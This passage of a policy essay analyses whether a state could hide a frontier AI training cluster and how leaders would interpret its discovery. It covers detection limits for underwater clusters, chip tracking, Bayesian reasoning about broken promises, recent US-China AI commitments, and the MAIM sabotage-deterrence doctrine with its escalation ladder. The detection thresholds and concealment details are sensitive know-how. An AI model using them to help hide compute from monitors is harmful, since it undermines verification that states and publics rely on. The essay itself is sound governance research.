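Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a frontier model on the seabed, using the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, and whether anyone would notice. They think observers would probably not detect the heat except in shallow, calm water. An underwater microphone would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometers to hear the cluster, and the sound would be ambiguous because the electrical transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, as do ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations.

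Satellites could see people building an underwater cluster, though they can't see a working one at the depths of today's underwater data centers. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the power cables that such a cluster would need. Ships would also have to keep returning for repairs. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted training about once every three hours. Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater clusters are possible but comparatively unlikely.

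Seismic sensors might pick up vibration from an underground cluster's cooling equipment. They have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are little use for a search.

### Chips, staff and intercepted messages

A government can track AI chips instead of looking for buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends focusing on the chips because fewer than 20 factories make them and, when the paper was published, most data centers did not use them. In principle, analysts can subtract the number of chips they have located from the number made to estimate how many remain unlocated.

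Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI did not trace to a named company, it attributed 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners, so an untraced chip may simply belong to a company too small for anyone to have recorded. A count of untraced chips puts a rough limit on the size of the largest cluster that could be hidden, but it doesn't show where such a cluster would be.

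Surveillance doesn't show what a cluster is used for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know what China does with its computing power without information about the customers.

Large clusters may also become less important. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if training continues to spread over many smaller sites, outsiders could within a decade lose much of their ability to detect it. Parshall is more hopeful about what a government could detect at home. If a large training run were spread over about 130 small sites in the United States, fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years, assuming inspectors recognize every site they visit. The federal workplace safety agency already makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

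People who work at a cluster might know what it is for, and there could be many of them because servers need regular attention. Parshall estimates one hands-on repair per year for every 16 chips, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 17 repairs a day.

Researchers disagree about how useful such witnesses would be. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call the effectiveness of both, and of national intelligence work, "unclear." Whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on how well those people lie. A technician who replaces the cables may also not know what the government plans to do with the model.

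Intercepted data would probably help little, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten think the traffic going in and out is at best a weak clue. Intercepted conversations between officials could reveal much more, but in the Cuban case eavesdropping revealed that the brigade existed without revealing what it was for.

### Which model, for whom and to what end

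Google's data center in Omaha is well documented. Google owns the chips, regulators hold documents about the site, and Epoch AI has studied its cooling towers fan by fan. Yet Epoch AI still marks its listing of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative." If outsiders can't be sure who uses this site, they are unlikely to learn who uses a guarded compound in a rival state from pictures of it.

The argument from size at Fordow has no obvious AI equivalent. Companies run clusters of every size for ordinary commercial purposes, so the number of chips can't rule out an innocent use. A government could also use a cluster for medical research one month and for planning cyberattacks the next without changing anything that a satellite can see. A cluster's size is therefore probably weak evidence of hostile intentions, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

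Guards are some evidence that a site is not an ordinary commercial data center, but a government that feared sabotage would post them too.

A sharp photograph can make a chain of uncertain judgments look like a single fact. Suppose analysts are 90% sure that a building is a data center. If it is, they are 80% sure that it holds AI chips, and if it does, 70% sure that the army controls them. The chance that all three judgments are true is only about 50%, and the analysts have not yet assessed the army's plans. The photograph mainly supports the first judgment, so a leader who finds it convincing may become too confident about the others.

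### Whether the picture is vivid

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes data centers as "warehouses packed with specialized chips," and they do look like warehouses from above. A picture of a warehouse with cooling equipment is concrete, but most people would find it dull, so it is only partly vivid.

A data center's size might impress some viewers, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that news organizations like to use satellite pictures of data centers as illustrations. But a hidden cluster would probably be much smaller than the site of Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana, which Epoch AI measured at 11 square kilometers. The main buildings at Colossus, one of the largest training clusters operating in 2025, cover only 0.07 square kilometers, or about ten soccer fields.

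If Huawei had never announced the Horinger site and an American satellite had found it, the picture would be the same as the one on Epoch AI's website, with the same fans and parked cars, but a president would probably see it very differently. The difference would come from being told that the site was secret. A camera can't record secrecy, because it is a fact about what the owner told other people, so an official has to explain it to the leader in words.

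Soldiers and tunnels show up in pictures, and people associate them with war, so they would make the discovery more vivid while adding little evidence of hostile intentions. A tunnel entrance may even be less informative than an open site, because analysts can't count hidden cooling units.

The photograph would not show that the rival had broken a promise, yet in the worked example above, the broken promise supplied nearly all the information about the rival's intentions. It could also be the most emotional part of the discovery, so it would be hard to tell how much of a strong reaction came from vividness.

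A researcher could separate these influences by showing everyone the same photograph of a data center and changing only the text beneath it. Some people would read that the owner had announced the site, others that the owner had kept it secret, and a third group that its existence broke a signed agreement. The researcher could then compare reactions to the photograph with and without soldiers at the gate to measure how much the image itself adds.

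## How the exposure of a hidden AI cluster would be read

There is no well-documented case of one state exposing another's secret AI cluster, so any account of how leaders would react is a prediction. The predictions below, some of which may prove wrong in the first real case, are based on summits and invasions, experiments on threats and health leaflets, and old disputes about radars and tunnels.

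### What each approach predicts

Suppose American intelligence finds an undeclared cluster in China, and the president and the agencies start out equally suspicious of China's plans.

| Approach | Prediction for the president | Prediction for the agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Rational updating | A little more suspicious after a bare discovery, much more after a breach of an agreement that benign states usually keep | The same as the president |
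| Capabilities thesis | More suspicious the more computing the cluster adds | The same as the president |
| Behavior thesis | More suspicious if the site breaks a binding agreement, otherwise little change | The same as the president |
| Selective attention thesis | Most suspicious if China's leader had personally denied having such a site, with size mattering little | More suspicious the larger the cluster, with broken assurances mattering little |

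Only the selective attention thesis predicts that the president and the agencies will disagree. It implies that a cluster of 100,000 chips that broke no promise would trouble the agencies more than the president, while a cluster of 5,000 chips would trouble the president more if Xi Jinping had denied its existence in person. Cases like these would best distinguish the theories, because a huge cluster that also broke a promise would alarm everybody.

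A rational president could also react strongly to a false denial, because hostile governments probably have more to lie about. But a rational agency with the same beliefs would react just as strongly, and the archives show that agencies mostly didn't.

The prediction about leaders has better evidence, though Chamberlain and Carter were also reacting to invasions, which the exposure of a data center would not involve. The prediction about agencies is less certain. They judged Soviet intentions by missiles partly because they had spent decades learning to count them, whereas AI chips are mostly commercial goods. Agencies may still rely on the number of chips because they know how to estimate it.

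If so, they could repeat the circular reasoning of their 1980s estimates of Soviet forces. An analyst who assumes that a hidden site is a crash military program will probably assume that it holds the best chips available. The assumption about chips can multiply the estimate of the site's computing power several times, and the inflated estimate will look like proof of a crash program.

### What would shift the reading

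How far a discovery should change a leader's mind depends on what the leader already thought. In the worked example above, a hostile signatory was 10 times as likely as a benign one to have a site that broke an inspection agreement. A leader who had put the chance of hostility at 5% should move to about 34%, one who started at 20% should move to 71%, and one who started at 90% should move to 99%. The moderately suspicious leader moves furthest, while the most suspicious one was already close to certain. Reagan was roughly in that last position when the Krasnoyarsk radar came to light.

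Real leaders' judgments may differ from these figures. If people accept evidence that suits them and discount the rest, a trusting leader will look for an excuse, such as that a provincial company built the site without telling Beijing, while a less trusting leader will dismiss that excuse even when it is true.

In the same example, a hidden site was nearly worthless as evidence against a state that had signed nothing. Cases between a signed ban and no promise at all are harder to judge. Leaders often leave summits with a vague sense that they understand each other, as Carter did after Vienna. A hidden site can go against that understanding without breaking a written agreement, so the leader feels deceived even though the government's lawyers find no violation. The selective attention thesis predicts that this feeling will influence the leader more than the lawyers will.

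Who reveals the site also matters. A government whose own agencies find it can keep quiet, gather more evidence and choose when to disclose it, as the Obama administration did with Fordow. If an ally provides the picture, the leader has to consider the ally's motives. An ally that wants a tougher policy toward China would share the picture whether or not it thought the site was dangerous, and it may have kept back nine pictures of similar sites that turned out to be ordinary. The same picture is more persuasive from a government that has been vouching for China and will look foolish when the news comes out.

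If a private analyst publishes a satellite image of the cluster, governments cannot control when it is revealed. This could become routine, because anyone can buy satellite imagery and the Federation of American Scientists wants it used to help monitor future AI agreements. The exposures described earlier suggest that publication would change a leader's public actions more than the leader's private beliefs.

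What the owner does next is further evidence. Suppose that after a breach is discovered, a careful observer puts the chance that the owner is hostile at 38%, as in the worked example. Suppose also that a hostile owner would then open the site to inspectors 10% of the time and a benign one 40% of the time. If the owner opens it, the estimate falls to about 14%. If the owner refuses, it rises only to about 48%, because most benign owners would have refused too.

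The offer of inspection has to come quickly, because technicians can delete a model in minutes and truck the chips away in days. At Kumchang-ri, the shape of the tunnels was still informative after months of negotiation, but inspectors who arrived at an AI cluster two months late might learn how much power it could draw and very little about what it had been doing. Continuous monitoring would be better evidence than a single visit. But if the agencies behave as they did with Gorbachev, they will give the owner little credit until the chips are removed.

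### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The United States and China, which have the largest AI programs, have begun to give each other assurances. When Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should discuss AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave the same account from the Chinese side. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, but it found no major breakthroughs.

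Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but not what it means. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both leaders thought humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,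 Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

According to these public accounts, the commitments the two governments have announced do not limit the number or size of clusters a country may build, or require it to declare them. The discovery of a secret Chinese cluster would therefore not show that China had broken any of these commitments, and a careful observer should treat the cluster like one in a state that has signed no agreement. A photograph of the cluster also could not show whether a human approves China's military decisions.

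The assurances are also not costly signals, because a government that planned to use AI to coerce its neighbors could attend a dialogue and answer a hotline as easily as any other. American chip policy is a costlier signal, but hardly a reassuring one for Beijing. AsiaOne reports that in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries' data centers. The restrictions give even a benign Chinese government another reason to conceal a cluster, because publicity might expose the suppliers of any chips that reached the cluster illegally.

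Trump and Xi's personal relationship may matter more than the texts. Their meeting in Shenzhen was their third in 2026, and a fourth is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Trump, who publicly called his intelligence agencies wrong about Iran, resembles the leaders whom Yarhi-Milo expects to rely most on personal impressions. If he took "guardrails" to include something about secret projects, he could see an exposed cluster as a betrayal even though Xi had promised nothing of the kind. Or he might explain the site away because he trusts Xi, as Chamberlain explained away the warnings about Hitler. The theory predicts that his impression of Xi would matter, but not which of these reactions it would produce.

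The incident channel could still be useful, because it would let Washington ask about a compound before anyone published a picture. An honest answer could settle the matter if inspectors could check it. A refusal to answer would reveal little. A flat denial that was later proved false would be the most informative outcome, because the rival would have lied to another government, even though the site itself broke no promise. That outcome would also be the most likely to enrage a president, so asking would improve the evidence but add to the risk of an angry response.

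### A deterrence regime that depends on reading projects correctly

A misread cluster would be most dangerous if governments had already decided to sabotage threatening AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments will sabotage projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Rivals would have reason to fear that a state with such a system could invent weapons faster than anyone else could respond, or could lose control of it and endanger everybody, so they would disable the project before it was finished.

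If every state expects its rivals to stop any bid for AI dominance before it succeeds, none will dare to try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Their ladder of possible attacks begins with spying, followed by covert sabotage, such as an insider tampering with training data. It then rises to open cyberattacks on power or cooling, missile strikes on data centers and, at the top, threats against targets unrelated to AI. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), but under MAD states threaten to retaliate after a nuclear attack, while under MAIM they threaten to stop a project before it succeeds.

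A state can expect to lose its project if any rival believes that the project poses an unacceptable risk. MAIM therefore depends on what governments believe about data centers they can't enter. A false alarm could lead to an attack on a data center that runs chatbots, and a missed project could go ahead undeterred. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that "rumors alone can spark fears" about fortified data centers, and they want inspections that distinguish destabilizing projects from ordinary services. They suggest that AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site complies, so that no human inspector learns the owner's secrets.

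MAIM doesn't require leaders to judge a rival's intentions, because in its logic a well-meaning state that might lose control of a superintelligence is as dangerous as a hostile one that keeps control. This is close to the capabilities thesis, and the archives give reason to doubt that leaders think that way. But a leader can attack a capability without deciding what its owner intends, as Trump did in Iran in 2025.

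Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centers far from cities so that an attack would not endanger residents. This would make photographs harder to interpret, because people also picture secret projects in isolated compounds. If states followed the advice, isolation would no longer be evidence of anything, but only for observers who knew about the advice.

Hiding a cluster could also provoke a rival to attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that the United States would lose by racing to superintelligence, whether or not it could keep the project secret. China could copy the results and keep pace if it could spy on the project, and might attack if it couldn't. According to the paper, the project probably couldn't stay secret anyway, because China could watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers.

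### The critics and the replies

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives examples of two ways to misread a rival. In the first, Washington sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is racing ahead, when China is only preparing a national cloud computing service. In the second, American spies miss a new kind of model, and China reaches superintelligence unopposed.

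Arnold thinks chips, computing power and data centers are unreliable measures of progress, because better algorithms and more efficient learning can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for spies or inspectors to follow, and in many laboratories at once. Fear of missing a breakthrough gives a government a reason to strike early, which gives a rival that knows this a reason to strike first.

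If Arnold is right, leaders will give photographs of clusters more attention than they deserve, because the building is the easiest part of an AI project to see, whether or not it is the most important part.

Others doubt that deterrence would hold even if states could see each other's AI projects clearly. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, notes that a nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line and argues that MAIM has no equivalent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the important decision makers already believe in it, and that there is always somebody who hasn't heard of it. A government unaware of the theory might hide a cluster from thieves without realizing that rivals would consider it a target.

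Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They propose a red line at the point where AI systems take over AI research entirely and start designing their successors. They say most projections put months or years between that point and superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act. They also argue that vague limits can deter. Nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although Washington has never said exactly how destructive an attack would have to be to bring a nuclear response. They add that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse.

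The comparison with the power grid is not much help with hidden clusters. Everyone can tell when a grid goes dark, so only the victim's response is unclear. With a cluster, outsiders would also have to guess whether the forbidden activity had started, because the rows of cooling fans look the same either way.

Whether MAIM makes things worse depends largely on whether states would sabotage one another's projects anyway. If they would, agreed escalation ladders and inspections can only help, but if they wouldn't, a doctrine that treats rival projects as targets could turn misreadings into attacks. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* offers limited support for the view that they would. In its simplest model, a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotage regardless of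 what the other does. Defecting is always the better choice in such a game, so the result follows from the choice of model and is not evidence about Washington or Beijing.

Hendrycks and Khoja also write that if a state fortifies its project and keeps rejecting transparency and negotiation while others escalate, those others "will have ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions." That seems too strong given the figures above, where a refusal to admit inspectors raised the estimate only from 38% to 48%. For a refusal to raise it to 90%, no more than about 7% of benign states could refuse, even if every hostile state did.

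The escalation could also make the refusal less informative. Its early steps are espionage and sabotage, and a benign government that finds saboteurs in its data centers has more reason to fortify them and keep foreigners out. Pressure meant to expose hostile states may therefore lead benign ones to behave the same way.

### The complex outside Beijing

One writer has already tried to interpret a secretive site in China as a possible AI project. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building a military complex near Beijing. According to Babel's *China is building a military command center in Beijing*, satellite images showed a construction site of about 1,500 acres, 30 kilometers southwest of the city, where the main work had begun in mid-2024. Military analysts believed it could hold large bunkers for wartime commanders and expected it to become the world's largest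 command center.

Joe Webster suggested in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex might also hide a program to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council writing in a personal capacity, argued that the complex had the space, security and water for a giant data center, and that its official secrecy would provide an excuse for hiding one. He acknowledged that his case was weak and that there was no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there.

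The table separates what people saw from what they made of it.

| What observers saw or reported | What some of them inferred | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A 1,500-acre construction site | Room for an enormous AI campus | A large headquarters with housing and offices |
| Deep holes | Bunkers, or data halls out of satellites' view | Shelters for leaders who fear an attack, or ordinary basements |
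| Blocked roads and no commercial signs | A military project that could conceal an AI project | Any sensitive government building |
| A lake nearby | Cooling water, and cover for the heat | The lake was already there |
| No sign of AI computing | A secret program would hide the signs | There is no AI program there |

The satellite images don't establish even that the site is military. The Tribune's *Satellite images reveal China's wartime military complex in Beijing* quotes Renny Babiarz, a former government imagery analyst, who said the images suggested "several possible underground facilities" connected by possible passageways, and that a fuller assessment would need more data. It also reports that nobody had observed a military presence at the site. Defense Mirror's *China Building New Military Command Center* reports that the lack of commercial signs and online references fed speculation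 about a military purpose. It also notes that Beijing was redeveloping its western outskirts at the time, which could account for some of the demolition and digging. According to Xataka On's *Satellite Imagery Reveals the Scale of China’s Military Ambitions*, neither the US director of national intelligence nor the Chinese embassy in Washington commented further.

Suppose the analysts are right that it is a wartime command center. A government that fears a nuclear strike on its leaders has a defensive reason to build deep underground, and the United States has kept bunkers for the same purpose since the early Cold War. Safer commanders might feel less pressure to fire first in a crisis, or they might take more risks. The excavation doesn't establish which they would do, and it is even weaker evidence about AI.

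Webster's argument from size compares the floor space of one site with the land area of another. He calls the complex near Beijing far bigger than Meta's data center campus in Louisiana, which he puts at about 92 acres. That is roughly 4 million square feet, the floor space Meta announced for its buildings, whereas the 1,500 acres near Beijing is the whole site. Meta's whole site is larger, since Epoch AI measured it at 11 square kilometers and the one near Beijing covers about 6. The complex would still have plenty of room for a cluster, but so would thousands of other sites.

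The depth of the site may count against the idea that the country is racing to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that total costs could reach several hundred billion dollars. The delay would be a serious setback for a country in a hurry, though a country that expected sabotage might accept it. The construction itself probably won't settle the question, because the methods described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* may not distinguish a data center from other underground building work.

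Webster is right that a secret program would hide its traces, so the absence of visible computing is only weak evidence against his theory, though it can't be evidence for it. A large substation, cooling equipment out of proportion to the offices, or deliveries of AI chips would be much stronger evidence for the theory than the lake and the roadblocks, which are about as likely around a bunker as around a cluster.

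China may well have a state AGI effort somewhere. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* calls AGI a top-priority project for the Communist Party and describes an institute that the Beijing government helped to found in 2020 to pursue it. But a public ambition is a poor reason to single out one guarded building site. Even if the complex held a cluster, its purpose would still be unknown, because the army might use it for logistics or translation.

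### Why an exposure might cause little alarm

An exposed cluster might also attract little attention. Data centers are now so common that a picture of another one may not seem threatening. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless." A leader who does not intend to act has less reason to dwell on the evidence, and may be relieved to hear that the site is probably commercial.

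The current American position supports the same conclusion. Trump has resisted curbs on AI, so Washington would find it awkward to condemn China for building a large cluster. Bessent said in November that China's effort to make its own chips was probably many years behind, and an administration that believes this may see a hidden cluster as a sign of weakness. Its first question might be where the chips came from. If they were smuggled Nvidia chips, Congress and the press could spend weeks on export controls and hardly discuss China's intentions.

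However, familiarity makes only some discoveries less alarming. People are used to data centers that companies announce in press releases, but they have not had to react to one that a government hid behind a false company name and then denied. The Soviet brigade in Cuba was also an ordinary unit, but its exposure endangered a treaty.

Leaders could also be wrong to dismiss the discovery. If hostile states often hid clusters and benign ones seldom did, an exposed cluster would warrant more alarm than leaders would feel at something that looks so dull.

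### What exercises have tested

No published study or wargame appears to have tested how leaders or analysts would judge a rival's intentions after a hidden AI cluster was discovered. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the closest exercises, six runs of a scenario at the research organization RAND in which participants played senior American officials. They first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then they learned that an American company claimed to have already reached AGI and wanted government support.

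The participants' own theories strongly influenced their advice. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Those who worried more about AI escaping control were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. All of them had seen the same intelligence, as Carter and Vance had when they disagreed about Afghanistan.

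But the scenario told participants what China had decided, so they didn't have to infer it from the discovery of a building. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a tabletop game with a similar limit, in which players act as governments and AI companies in a race. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to try to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. This shows players can find such attacks plausible, which gives some support to MAIM, though players face no real consequences if they lose an imaginary war.

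Researchers could adapt RAND's format to address the missing question. In the opening turn, half the groups would learn that satellites had found an undeclared cluster and that China's president had personally denied its existence. The other half would learn only of the cluster. Some participants would play the U.S. president and others the head of an agency, and each would write an estimate of China's intentions.

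If each group gave only one answer, the small sample would be a problem. According to Rich Girven, who writes for the RAND team's newsletter, the team ran 52 exercises in a year, across nine scenarios. Even if all 52 were used for this question, comparing 26 with 26 would reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. That is more than twice the average effect of vividness on attitudes in psychology experiments. But the exercises lasted two hours each and totaled more than 1,400 player hours, which means about 700 seats. If every seat went to a different person, and all players wrote down their own estimates before anyone spoke, the same year of exercises could detect an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations.
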